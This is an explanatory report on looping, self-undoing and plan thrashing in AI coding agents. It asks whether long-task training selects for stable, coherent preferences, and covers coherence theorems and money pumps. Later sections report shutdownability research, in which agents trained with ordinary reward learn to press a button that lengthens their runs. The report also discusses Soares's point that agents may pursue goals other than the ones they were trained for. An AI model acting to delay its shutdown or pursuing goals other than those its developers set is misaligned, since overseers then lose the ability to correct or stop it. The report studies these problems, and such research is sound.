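# Do Long Tasks Select for Stable Preferences? Looping, Self-Undoing and Plan Thrashing in AI Agents

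## What loops, undone work and preference reversals are

An AI agent, in current usage, is a language model that carries out a task by acting on something outside itself, such as a code repository, a web browser or a company's records. Developers now give agents tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, and on these tasks agents sometimes repeat a search whose answer they already have, overwrite code that was already correct, or drop one plan for another and then return to the first. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and this behaviour makes success less likely, so the training might favour agents that want the same things at the end of a task as at its start. Whether it does depends on what counts as a change in what an agent wants, and much of the behaviour that looks like such a change has other causes.

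### How an agent works and how training changes it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or edit a file. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

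The software that does all this around the model is called the harness. It also keeps the history, which matters because the prompt is the model's only record of its earlier steps. A reason for choosing one design at step 10 can guide step 50 only if some trace of it is still in the prompt. The history can't grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the history nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a process called context compression or compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs in the summary, and warns that aggressive compression can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later.

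Most harnesses also set a limit on steps, time or cost. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first action to success, failure or that limit. The technical literature also calls it an "episode", "trajectory" or "rollout". Programmers would also call the normal cycle between model and tools a loop, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such iteration is common and often legitimate. This report is about unproductive loops.

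*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard picture of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards its environment returns. The policy is the rule, encoded in the model's weights, that gives the probability of each possible next output. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes a run as τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T), where o₀ is the task, each a is an output of the model and each later o is what the environment returns. The agent receives a single reward, R(τ), when the run ends, and zero for every step before the last. A reward that depends only on whether the finished task succeeded is called an outcome reward.

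*SWE-Master* (2026), for example, describes how its developers trained a coding agent on software issues. In the basic scheme, the reward is 1 if the agent's final patch (its set of changes to the code) passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each issue several times, and each attempt's score is its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. If one of four attempts succeeds, it scores 1 and each failure scores −1/3. The algorithm then makes the outputs in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

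The score applies to the whole run, so an agent that wrote a good function, deleted it and wrote it again before passing the tests receives credit for the deletion too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* that outcome-only training gives coding agents little direct guidance about intermediate decisions. In *AgentLens* (2026), 10.7% of the passing runs studied showed regression cycles, blind retries or other disorder that a pass-or-fail score doesn't capture.

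### Loops, self-undoing and thrashing

Suppose an agent must write a function that removes duplicates from a long list of customer records. The function could sort the list so that duplicates end up side by side (design A), or go through the list once and keep a lookup table of the records it has already seen (design B). Design B preserves the original order of the records, which design A loses, but it uses more memory.

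A loop is an action, or sequence of actions, that an agent repeats, returning to a situation it was already in without learning anything new. For example, an agent writes version A of a file, replaces it with B, restores A, and replaces it with B again, without running a test in between.

To count loops, *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classifies a step as looping if any earlier step in the run made the same tool call and got the same result. A repeated call that returns a new result does not count. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, so it got the same coordinates each time.

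*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, uses a narrower measure, which counts a loop only when an agent immediately repeats the same action in the same environment state without making progress. Neither rule fits the two-design example well. The *DeLoop* rule would flag only the fourth edit, the second identical replacement of A by B, and would miss even that if a few variable names had changed. The *OdysseyArena* measure would miss the alternation because no edit immediately repeats the one before it. The *DeLoop* rule can also flag useful steps. An agent that attempts a repair, reruns a test and gets the same error message has learned that the repair failed, but the rule can still flag the rerun because the call and the result match an earlier step.

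Self-undoing means reversing or overwriting progress that the agent itself made earlier in the run. It doesn't require repetition. If design B already passes every test, and the agent tears it out to try A and reaches the step limit with A half written, that single reversal is enough to fail the task. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, document a case in Django, a web framework. At turn 34 the model Qwen3-32B produced a fix identical to the reference solution, and the researchers confirmed that it passes the full test suite. Fourteen steps later the model made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of text and deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. The model was still attempting the same repair and made a clumsy edit, so it would be strange to call this a change of preference.

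Thrashing is repeated switching between plans or edits, none of which lasts. For code, Kim and colleagues count a run as thrashing when the agent attempts three or more edits to a file that the reference solution changes and none survives in the final patch. The duplicate-removing agent would thrash if it wrote A, then B, then a hybrid, and then abandoned the function to edit another file. Each of those edits may be new, so thrashing need not involve a loop. In one run they describe, GPT-5 tried four times to edit the right file. Two attempts failed because its own earlier edits had changed the text it was trying to replace, and its final patch changed an unrelated file.

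### Preferences, reversals and coherence

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Saying that an agent has a preference is a claim about what it would choose if both options were available, not about its feelings. A preference reversal occurs when an agent ranks A above B and later B above A, with no new information that would justify the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses the standard human example of a person who plans to save for retirement but prefers to spend the money as each chance to save comes near. A coding agent would show a similar reversal if it judged at step 10 that low memory use matters more than order, and at step 40 that order matters more, with the same instructions and test results in view.

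Goal drift is more gradual. An agent assigned to remove duplicates might start doing so, turn to making the function faster, and end up ignoring whether duplicates remain. It has drifted from its goal even if no single step reversed an earlier one.

Preferences are coherent when a single consistent ranking, or a utility function, can represent them. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a design C compares every record with every other, which is slow but preserves the order and needs almost no extra memory. The agent's preferences would be incoherent if it preferred A to C because A is faster, C to B because C uses less memory, and B to A because B preserves the order. Each judgement is defensible on its own, but together they require u(A) > u(C) > u(B) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. When outcomes are uncertain, a coherent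 agent must also rank its options by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Coherence and stability are different properties, although discussions of agents often treat them as one. The agent with the circle A, C, B never changes its mind about any pair of designs, so its preferences are stable, but they are incoherent because they form a circle. An agent that held one consistent ranking at step 10 and a different consistent ranking at step 40 would be coherent at each moment but unstable over the run.

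The classic argument against circular preferences is the money pump. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, and pays the dean $20 to switch. She prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, so she pays another $20. She prefers A to B for the same reason and pays $20 more. She now holds her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. The loss need not be money; it can be anything the agent cares about. A professor who knew the whole sequence in advance could refuse some of the trades, so this version works only against people who judge each offer by itself. Philosophers have built more elaborate versions that work against people who look ahead.

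An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The coding agent is in the same position, because its editing tool lets it exchange one design for another at any time. If it switches from design C to A for speed, then to B for order and back to C for memory, it has used three rewrites from a limited budget of steps and has the design it started with. Preference reversals waste effort in a similar way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) compares an inconsistent agent to a car whose two drivers keep swapping seats and want to go to different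 places, and to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities.

An agent can also undo its work when its preferences neither reverse nor form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son. Suppose obeying God and saving the boy are such different values that neither option is better, but they aren't equal either. Abraham may reasonably set out, and may reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But he is then worse off than if he had never left, because he has damaged his son's trust. Likewise, an agent with no settled ranking of A and B can build half of A and then switch to B without contradicting itself. For such cases, the philosopher Michael Bratman proposes sticking to a plan unless there is a problem with it. An agent that did this could stop wasting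 effort even if its preferences stayed incomplete.

### When a change of course is justified

Agents often have good reason to change course, and one that never reversed a decision would probably do badly. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), 71% of successful coding runs hit at least one error before succeeding. The agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

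Backtracking differs from reversal in that the agent learns something new before it changes course. If the agent has written B, runs the tests and finds that the lookup table exceeds the memory limit, then replacing B with A is learning. If it makes the same edit with no test run and nothing new in the instructions, the edit may be a reversal. The record of actions can look the same in both cases, so an observer has to check what the agent found out between writing B and replacing it. *Efficient Agents* (2025) draws a related distinction in its criteria for judging runs, which penalise "real loops" heavily but treat "benign repetitions", similar attempts with variations that bring progress, much more leniently.

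Going round in a full circle can be sensible. *Consistencies as meta preferences* counters the taxi example with someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose. This person keeps travelling the same circuit, at some cost, but their preferences are consistent because what is worth doing depends on the day.

The way agents are built makes some preference reversals hard to identify. Suppose an agent rejected A at step 10 for a good reason, and context compression then removed that reason from its history. If it returns to A at step 60, its choice contradicts the full record of the run but is consistent with the history it still has. The agent has lost information, but how it would rank the options given the same facts may not have changed. Chance can also look like a reversal. A language model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, so a model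 that is nearly indifferent between two designs may pick A at one step and B at a later one without any change in its dispositions. To establish a reversal, one would have to show the agent the same options with the same information at different points in a run, often enough to rule out chance.

### Consistency within a run, across runs and across tasks

Within-run stability means pursuing the same goals from the start of a run to its finish. Cross-run consistency means behaving the same way in separate runs of the same task. Consistency across tasks means keeping the same priorities from one task to another, such as putting low memory use ahead of preserving order in every function the agent writes.

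An agent can have one of these without the others. An agent that chooses design A in half of its runs and B in the other half, but always completes the one it chose, is inconsistent across runs and stable within each. An agent that always starts with A and abandons it halfway is consistent across runs but may be unstable within them. Outcome rewards affect consistency across runs and stability within them very differently. A test suite that accepts both designs gives either the same reward, so the agent doesn't have to choose the same one each time. *SWE-Master* uses a training method that depends on variation between runs. It had models attempt each issue between 3 and 12 times and kept only the issues with both successes and failures, because when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, each one scores zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

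Instability within a run is different because it does its harm during the behaviour that determines the reward. This is where long tasks could plausibly exert pressure, so the question is whether reinforcement learning on long tasks makes agents more likely to keep the same preferences from the first step of a run to the last. Fewer loops after training would not settle this, since an agent could also loop less because it makes better use of its history or has learned to finish whatever it starts.

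## The view that long tasks select for stable preferences

An agent that prefers one outcome at step 10 and another at step 40 divides its effort between them and may finish neither. On a longer task, it has more chances to change course and more finished work to lose when it does. Proponents conclude that training on long tasks will favour agents whose preferences stay the same throughout a run, even if no developer sets out to produce them.

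### Waste without an adversary

An agent that goes round in circles wastes time, which is a loss overall even if the fees in a money pump only pass to someone else. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point with a diner who pays a penny to go round a circle of pizza toppings. The penny can stand for the time spent moving slices around, which nobody else gains and which the diner could have used to get other things they wanted. The traveller who circles between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose would likewise lose the hours even if the taxis were free.

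Inconsistent preferences can waste resources even without circling. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving the most lives. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives with the same money. Leaving aside purchases too large to fit the budget, his spending is efficient only if all his decisions are consistent with a single price per life.

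A coding agent has a limited number of steps. Suppose it spends 30 of them fixing one failing test, then gives up on an equally important test that it knows would take five. It hasn't repeated or undone any work, but it could have used its steps better. If how much it valued passing tests changed between the two decisions, its preferences were unstable within the run, and counting loops would not reveal that.

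People can pay to undo their own choices even when their preferences aren't circular. Yudkowsky's example comes from the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a player gets anything, and a switch decides whether the prize is the certain million (A) or the 90% chance of five million (B). Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the toss goes well, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move it back. The player learned something from the toss, but that doesn't justify the backtracking, because the switch only mattered if the toss went well, and the player could have known from the start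 that they would then want A.

### Three ways waste could make agents more coherent

Waste changes an agent only if something responds to it. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways this could happen. The agent could reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents could favour coherent ones, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to know decision theory, because the waste itself creates the incentive.

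Grace illustrates self-reform with an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership. The bot accepts an offer at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes they paid extra for. If the bot wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these aims differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason by its own standards to weigh them consistently. An observer could also make sense of the purchases by inventing a different preference, such as liking to agree to things.

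To act on that reason, the bot must be able to notice the problem and change itself. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) expects self-improving AI systems to look for every weakness in their own decision-making and remove those that would not take too many resources to fix. A language model that cannot alter its weights during a run can do less, but if it notices that it keeps alternating between two designs, it can write down a decision and stick to it. The decision will not outlast the run unless the harness saves it.

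Reinforcement learning, for example, could favour coherent agents without the agents noticing anything. Suppose a model attempts the duplicate-removal task four times. In three attempts it switches between designs until it reaches the step limit, and in the fourth it keeps to design B and passes the tests. Training then makes the outputs of the fourth attempt more likely, including those where it could have switched designs but didn't. Over thousands of tasks, this could make the model much more likely to continue what it has started.

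Developers also have their own reasons to correct an agent. Grace describes an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI's preferences might be consistent, if it always values red balls more on Tuesdays. But the owner and the AI together have still done worse than they could have, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. Pressure from developers therefore favours agents that apply their developers' priorities, which is a stronger requirement than having consistent priorities.

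Competition between models could have a similar effect, because customers would leave an agent that keeps rewriting its work for one that finishes. Omohundro points out that markets and biological evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Training has a similar limit, because it can correct only inconsistencies that reduce reward on the training tasks. An agent could have circular preferences among outcomes that no training task offers, and training would put no pressure on them.

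Grace doesn't claim to know how strong any of these pressures are. She notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, but she cautions against inferring too much from this, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. She focuses on self-reform and expects the other two routes to be similar, but says she has not thought them through. Selection by training, the route most relevant to today's agents, is therefore among the less developed parts of her argument. But keeping the same goals for one run is a much weaker requirement than full coherence, and people who choose inconsistently in the Allais problem can still complete long projects such as building a house.

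### What long tasks require

Another argument for the view is that anything that completes a task of several hundred steps must direct nearly all of them at the same result, because it would not finish if it kept changing its goal. This applies equally to a person, a company, or a language model with its harness. The more steps and kinds of work a task involves, the more closely whatever completes it must resemble an agent with that task as its goal. AI developers want systems that can complete such tasks, so on this argument they are already selecting for coherence over time.

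Supporters point to how the industry measures progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cites a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. A model with a longer horizon can keep longer work on course. But the measure is based on completed tasks, so it would also rise if the model made fewer mistakes at each step or kept better notes.

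The argument from tasks also applies to the whole system that does the work, which may include much more than the model. Suppose a model would choose afresh between designs A and B every time it was asked, but the harness adds "B was chosen at step 10 and the decision is final" to each prompt. The system then sticks to B, though the model's own ranking of the designs may be as unsteady as before. So even if every successful run is coherent, it doesn't follow that training gives the model stable preferences.

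Some supporters try to close this gap by arguing that the parts of a mind that plan for the long term will gradually gain control over the parts that don't. Sceptics reply that a model's training data and environment influence what it becomes far more than its present inclinations do.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI researcher Nate Soares connects success on long tasks with "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

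Long real-world tasks keep presenting unexpected obstacles. An agent that switched targets at each one would rarely reach its original target, so Soares expects ability on long tasks and wanting to increase together. He says the point seems almost tautological to him, which makes it hard to dispute but also limits what it can show about training. If wanting just means reliably steering towards an outcome, then an agent that reliably completes long tasks wants things by definition. That leaves open what inside the agent makes it steer reliably.

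Soares adds that an agent may steer towards a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to produce. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. An agent could likewise keep the same goal for a whole run even if that goal isn't the one it was given. It could also have more than one goal. A later review of Soares's post notes that an AI could want both to complete a long task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. An agent that always resolved the conflict the same way would have stable preferences.

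Another argument connects coherence directly to training. The professor in the money pump could have protected herself if she had known every offer in advance, but supporters of the view reply that real agents seldom know what choices they will face. For example, a coding agent can't tell at step 10 which tests will fail at step 60.

An agent could try to protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But suppose it rejects a fast design and a memory-saving design in favour of a third, which turns out to be impossible. If the first two are now available only in slightly worse versions, the agent can't choose either and is stuck. An agent with a consistent ranking of all the designs would take the better of the two, without needing to remember everything it had rejected. Supporters conclude that training a neural network to solve problems without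 getting stuck also trains it to have more coherent preferences. But training might instead produce a solution that is less tidy than a consistent ranking but works well enough on the training tasks.

### How much undoing costs

A simple model shows how much self-undoing slows an agent down. The agent must complete N subgoals in order. At each step it completes the next subgoal with probability p, or undoes the last one it completed with probability q = 1 − p. When no subgoals are complete, an undoing step is wasted. The run ends when all N subgoals are complete.

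Let h_i be the expected number of steps it takes to get from i completed subgoals to i + 1. Starting from zero, the agent takes one step and, with probability q, has to try again:

h_0 = 1 + q·h_0, so h_0 = 1/p.

From any later point, an undoing step sends the agent back to i − 1. It must then regain subgoal i before it can try for i + 1 again:

h_i = 1 + q·(h_(i−1) + h_i), so h_i = 1/p + r·h_(i−1), where r = q/p.

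Applying this repeatedly gives, for q other than 0.5,

h_i = (1/p)·(1 + r + r² + … + r^i) = (1 − r^(i+1))/(p − q).

The expected length of the whole run is the sum of these from h_0 to h_(N−1):

E = N/(p − q) − q(1 − r^N)/(p − q)².

When q = 0.5, r equals 1 and h_i is 2(i + 1), so the total is N(N + 1). The table shows the results for tasks with 20 and 40 subgoals.

| Probability of undoing, q | Expected steps, 20 subgoals | Expected steps, 40 subgoals | Increase when the task doubles |
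|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 33 | 66 | 2.0 times |
| 0.4 | 90 | 190 | 2.1 times |
| 0.45 | 156 | 355 | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 420 | 1,640 | 3.9 times |

For most values of q, the expected number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The agent gains p − q subgoals per step on average. At q = 0.2 that is 0.6, so 20 subgoals take about 20/0.6, or 33, steps. The second term in the formula is a small correction for the start of the run, where the agent has little or nothing to undo. On long tasks r^N is close to zero and the correction stops growing; at q = 0.4 it settles at 10 steps. From then on, each extra subgoal adds the same 1/(p − q) steps.

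This changes as q approaches one half. Forward and backward steps then nearly cancel out, r is close to 1, and each subgoal takes longer than the one before. At q = 0.5, the first subgoal takes two steps on average and the twentieth takes 40. Above one half, the agent is more likely to step backward than forward, and the total number of steps grows exponentially with the number of subgoals, reaching about 50,000 for 20 subgoals at q = 0.6.

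These numbers only partly support the view. An agent that undoes its work almost as often as it makes progress would gain a lot from stability, since cutting q from 0.5 to 0.4 saves 330 steps on the shorter task. But cutting q from 0.01 to zero saves less than half a step, so training could eliminate severe thrashing while barely reducing occasional reversals. Longer tasks don't necessarily increase the proportion of extra steps, either. At q = 0.2, an agent needs about two-thirds more steps than one that never undoes its work, whether the task has 20 subgoals or 200.

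The case for the view is stronger if a change of mind destroys more than the latest piece of work. Suppose each undoing step sends the agent back to zero, as when it abandons one plan and starts on another. Let F_N be the expected number of steps to complete N subgoals. The agent must complete N − 1 subgoals and then take one more step. With probability q, that step fails and the agent has to start again. So F_N = F_(N−1) + 1 + q·F_N, which gives F_N = (p^(−N) − 1)/q.

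Even rare reversals now add many steps to long tasks. At q = 0.05, the agent needs about 36 steps for 20 subgoals, 136 for 40 and nearly 3,400 for 100. If each reversal undid only the last subgoal, the same agent would need about 22, 44 and 111. Real tasks fall somewhere between the two versions. Changing the method for removing duplicates may mean rewriting only one function, while changing how all the customer records are stored may mean redoing most of the project.

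### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the undoing. When Qwen3-32B repeated its correct repair in Django and deleted a neighbouring line by mistake, it lost progress just as if it had changed its mind about the repair. The view therefore assumes that preference reversals cause a substantial share of self-undoing. If q is 0.2 on a task with 20 subgoals, and reversals account for a tenth of q, eliminating every reversal would lower q to 0.18 and save about two of the 33 steps. Eliminating all the other causes would lower it to 0.02 and save 12. In that case, training the agent to be careful could save many more steps than training it to have stable preferences.

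The view also assumes that training penalises wasted steps. In the model, an agent finishes eventually as long as q is below 1, so a reward for success alone would be the same whether the agent took 20 steps or 420. Wasted steps lower the reward only if something else penalises slow runs, such as a step limit or a discount on late success.

Finally, the view assumes that stable preferences are the easiest way for training to reduce the waste. Grace gives some reason to think that incoherent preferences would change modestly. If a creature sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen, she expects reform to fix the value at about twelve rather than create an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. But she compares only different changes in preferences, and training could reduce undoing without changing preferences at all. It could teach an agent to consult its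 notes or reread a file before editing it. It could also teach the agent to finish whatever design it has started, even if it would choose a different one when asked again at step 40. That agent's preferences would still reverse during the run without the reversals showing in its actions.

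## The view that success does not require coherent preferences

Coherent preferences would stop an agent from going round in circles, but they may not be necessary. Critics of the argument from waste hold that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid undoing its own work, as long as it follows a simple rule about the options it has already turned down. If they are right, long tasks could heavily penalise agents for undoing their own work without pushing them towards coherence.

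### What the theorems require

Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems" to claim that an agent will end up worse off than it needed to be if its choices don't maximise expected utility. Critics reply that no theorem shows this. The usual candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which shows that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The other two conditions, independence and continuity, concern gambles. The theorem only establishes when preferences can be represented this way, so it doesn't show that an agent that violates a condition will end up worse off than it needed to be.

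The complete class theorem does deal with dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some other policy never does worse and sometimes does better. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments for coherence are money pumps, which are not theorems and depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Completeness matters most among the four conditions because the money pumps for the other three in *Money-Pump Arguments* all assume it.

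An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Any small improvement to one option will make an indifferent agent prefer that option, but an agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither. For example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

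Giving unranked options the same utility doesn't work, as *Why Not Subagents?* shows with a pizza example. Suppose someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal. No utility function can represent these preferences, even though they contain no cycle.

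### The rule on a small decision tree

Suppose the duplicate-removing agent has finished design A, which sorts the records. It can submit A, or delete it and start on design B, which uses a lookup table. If it deletes A, it faces a second choice partway through B, between finishing B and writing A again. By then it has too few steps left to document the code, so going back would produce a slightly worse result, A−. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no ranking between A and B or between B and A−.

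Its preferences allow it to delete A, because it doesn't prefer A to B. They also allow it to go back, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have submitted A, much as Abraham ends up worse off by setting out and turning back.

The critics' rule is that an agent should never choose an option if it earlier turned down one it strictly prefers. The agent turns A down when it deletes it. A− is worse than A, so the rule excludes A− at the second choice and the agent finishes B. The agent can still submit A at the start, but it can no longer end up with A−.

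An agent never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which options are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent moves on to a second choice only if at least one result there is no worse than what it gives up, so it always has an option that the rule permits. It also cannot prefer an excluded option to a permitted one. If it preferred A− to B, it would also prefer A to B, because it prefers A to A−, and the rule would then exclude B as well.

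The rule also leaves the preferences incomplete, which a fresh run could show. If the agent starts with nothing written and can produce only B or A−, it hasn't turned anything down, so it may choose either. An agent that ranked A and B equally, and both above A−, would choose B every time, although the two agents could look the same in this tree.

Circular preferences are a harder case, as with the agent that prefers A to the slow design C, C to B, and B to A. If it starts with C and switches to A, the rule stops it from switching to B, because it has already turned down C, which it prefers to B. The agent therefore stops after one rewrite, but it must keep A even though it prefers B.

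If all three designs stay available, the rule eventually leaves this agent with nothing to choose. Suppose it picks A first, turning down B and C. At the next choice, the rule excludes A because the agent prefers B, and excludes B because it prefers C. The agent must switch to C and turn down A. The rule then excludes all three designs, because each is worse than one the agent has turned down. The rule works for preferences with gaps, but an agent with circular preferences would need something more, such as a fixed limit on rewrites.

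### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

The supporters' objection about unforeseen choices applies to this tree too. Suppose the agent deletes A, starts on B, and discovers that B's lookup table exceeds the memory limit. Only A− is left, and the rule excludes it, so the agent has to break the rule or submit nothing.

However, a complete ranking wouldn't have saved the lost work. An agent that ranked B above A would also have deleted A, run into the memory limit and gone back to A−. Both agents lose the documentation because they didn't know about the limit, and both should have tested B's memory use before deleting anything. But an agent with a complete ranking has a clear choice once B has failed, which is to take A−.

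*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a less literal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that could give the same answer. The agent first identifies which of the plans still available are acceptable, then uses its earlier comparisons only to break ties between them. The tie-break selects B over A−, but the agent can take A− if it is the only option left. The article proves that an agent that uses this rule and reasons backwards from later choices avoids dominated plans even under uncertainty, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

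Uncertainty here means that the agent knows what might happen and can assign probabilities to it. An agent that suspects B might exceed the memory limit can include "go back to A−" in its plan from the start. A possibility it never considered could instead lead it to act as if it had filled in some of its missing rankings. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves limits on this effect. The agent fills in nothing unless new options appear, and even then some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it faces. But these proofs don't cover chance events, and a coding agent has to deal with unforeseen options and chance together.

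The supporters' other objection is that the rule is a more complicated way to get the same result as coherent preferences, since an agent with a complete ranking doesn't need to remember what it has rejected. Such an agent would delete A and finish B if it ranked B above A, and would submit A if it ranked B below A. It would not end up with A− on this tree in either case.

An agent with a complete ranking does not need to remember what it turned down, which is a real advantage for language models. If context compression removes the fact that an agent without such a ranking once had a finished version of A, the agent sees only B and A− and may take A−. But a complete ranking protects the agent only if it reaches the same ranking each time. A model that rates B very slightly above A may reverse that judgement in its next sample, and would then benefit from remembering what it had turned down.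 The objection also shows only that a coherent agent would be simpler to describe. Training might still produce the rule, or a rough habit like it, first.

### Choosing at random and then acting effectively

An agent with gaps in its preferences must be able to pick arbitrarily between unranked options and then pursue its choice competently. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to do something close to this. They were looking for a way to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, and proposed giving an agent preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so that it would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

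The agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent entered a square with a button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins they collected, and ten with a reward that shrank when an agent kept choosing the same run length.

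For the second group, training consisted of series of 64 attempts at the same grid. In attempt number i, a coin of value c earned

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier attempts in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ was 0.9. Suppose an agent has chosen the long run twice and then collects the best coin on its third attempt. It earns 0.9 if it chooses the long run again, and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Simply alternating would be a good strategy, but the agent couldn't tell one attempt from another, since it observed only its position and which coins and buttons remained. Its best policy was therefore to choose each length with equal probability.

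The researchers measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths this is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and 1 if it chooses each half the time. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen:

usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l).

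An agent that chose each length half the time and always took the best coin would score 1. If it took a coin worth 1 in its short runs instead of the one worth 2, it would score 0.75.

After 131,072 attempts, the agents with the special reward averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for those with the ordinary reward. Choosing randomly between lengths therefore reduced usefulness only slightly within each length, and the two groups learned to collect coins about equally fast.

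In a further test, the researchers kept the value of the coin for one length at 1 and varied the value of the other coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. This resembles the test for a preferential gap, in which a small improvement fails to settle the choice. But the researchers trained separate agents for each coin value, so the test did not show that any single agent would ignore an improvement.

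Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a neutral agent can score perfectly on usefulness while giving up any number of coins, because the measure compares it only with the best it could have done in the length it chose. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, an agent that chose each length half the time and one that always pressed the button would both score 1, although the first would collect 51 on average and the second 100.

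Rewards based on outcomes penalize an agent by the full amount it loses when it chooses a worse option. The agents trained with the ordinary reward moved at random at first, but learned to press the button almost every time because the longer run earned more reward. Gaps in an agent's preferences are therefore most likely to survive ordinary training when they are between options that earn the same reward, such as two designs that pass the same tests. The experiment shows that an agent can choose randomly and still be competent, but when the options earned different rewards, training needed a special reward to produce this combination.

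Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. On grids outside the training set, their agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with the ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. Each prompt for the language models offered the best and worst versions of a short run and a long run. Training lowered the combined probability that Qwen3-8B gave the long options from 0.995 to 0.487, and the trained model almost never picked the worse version of either length.

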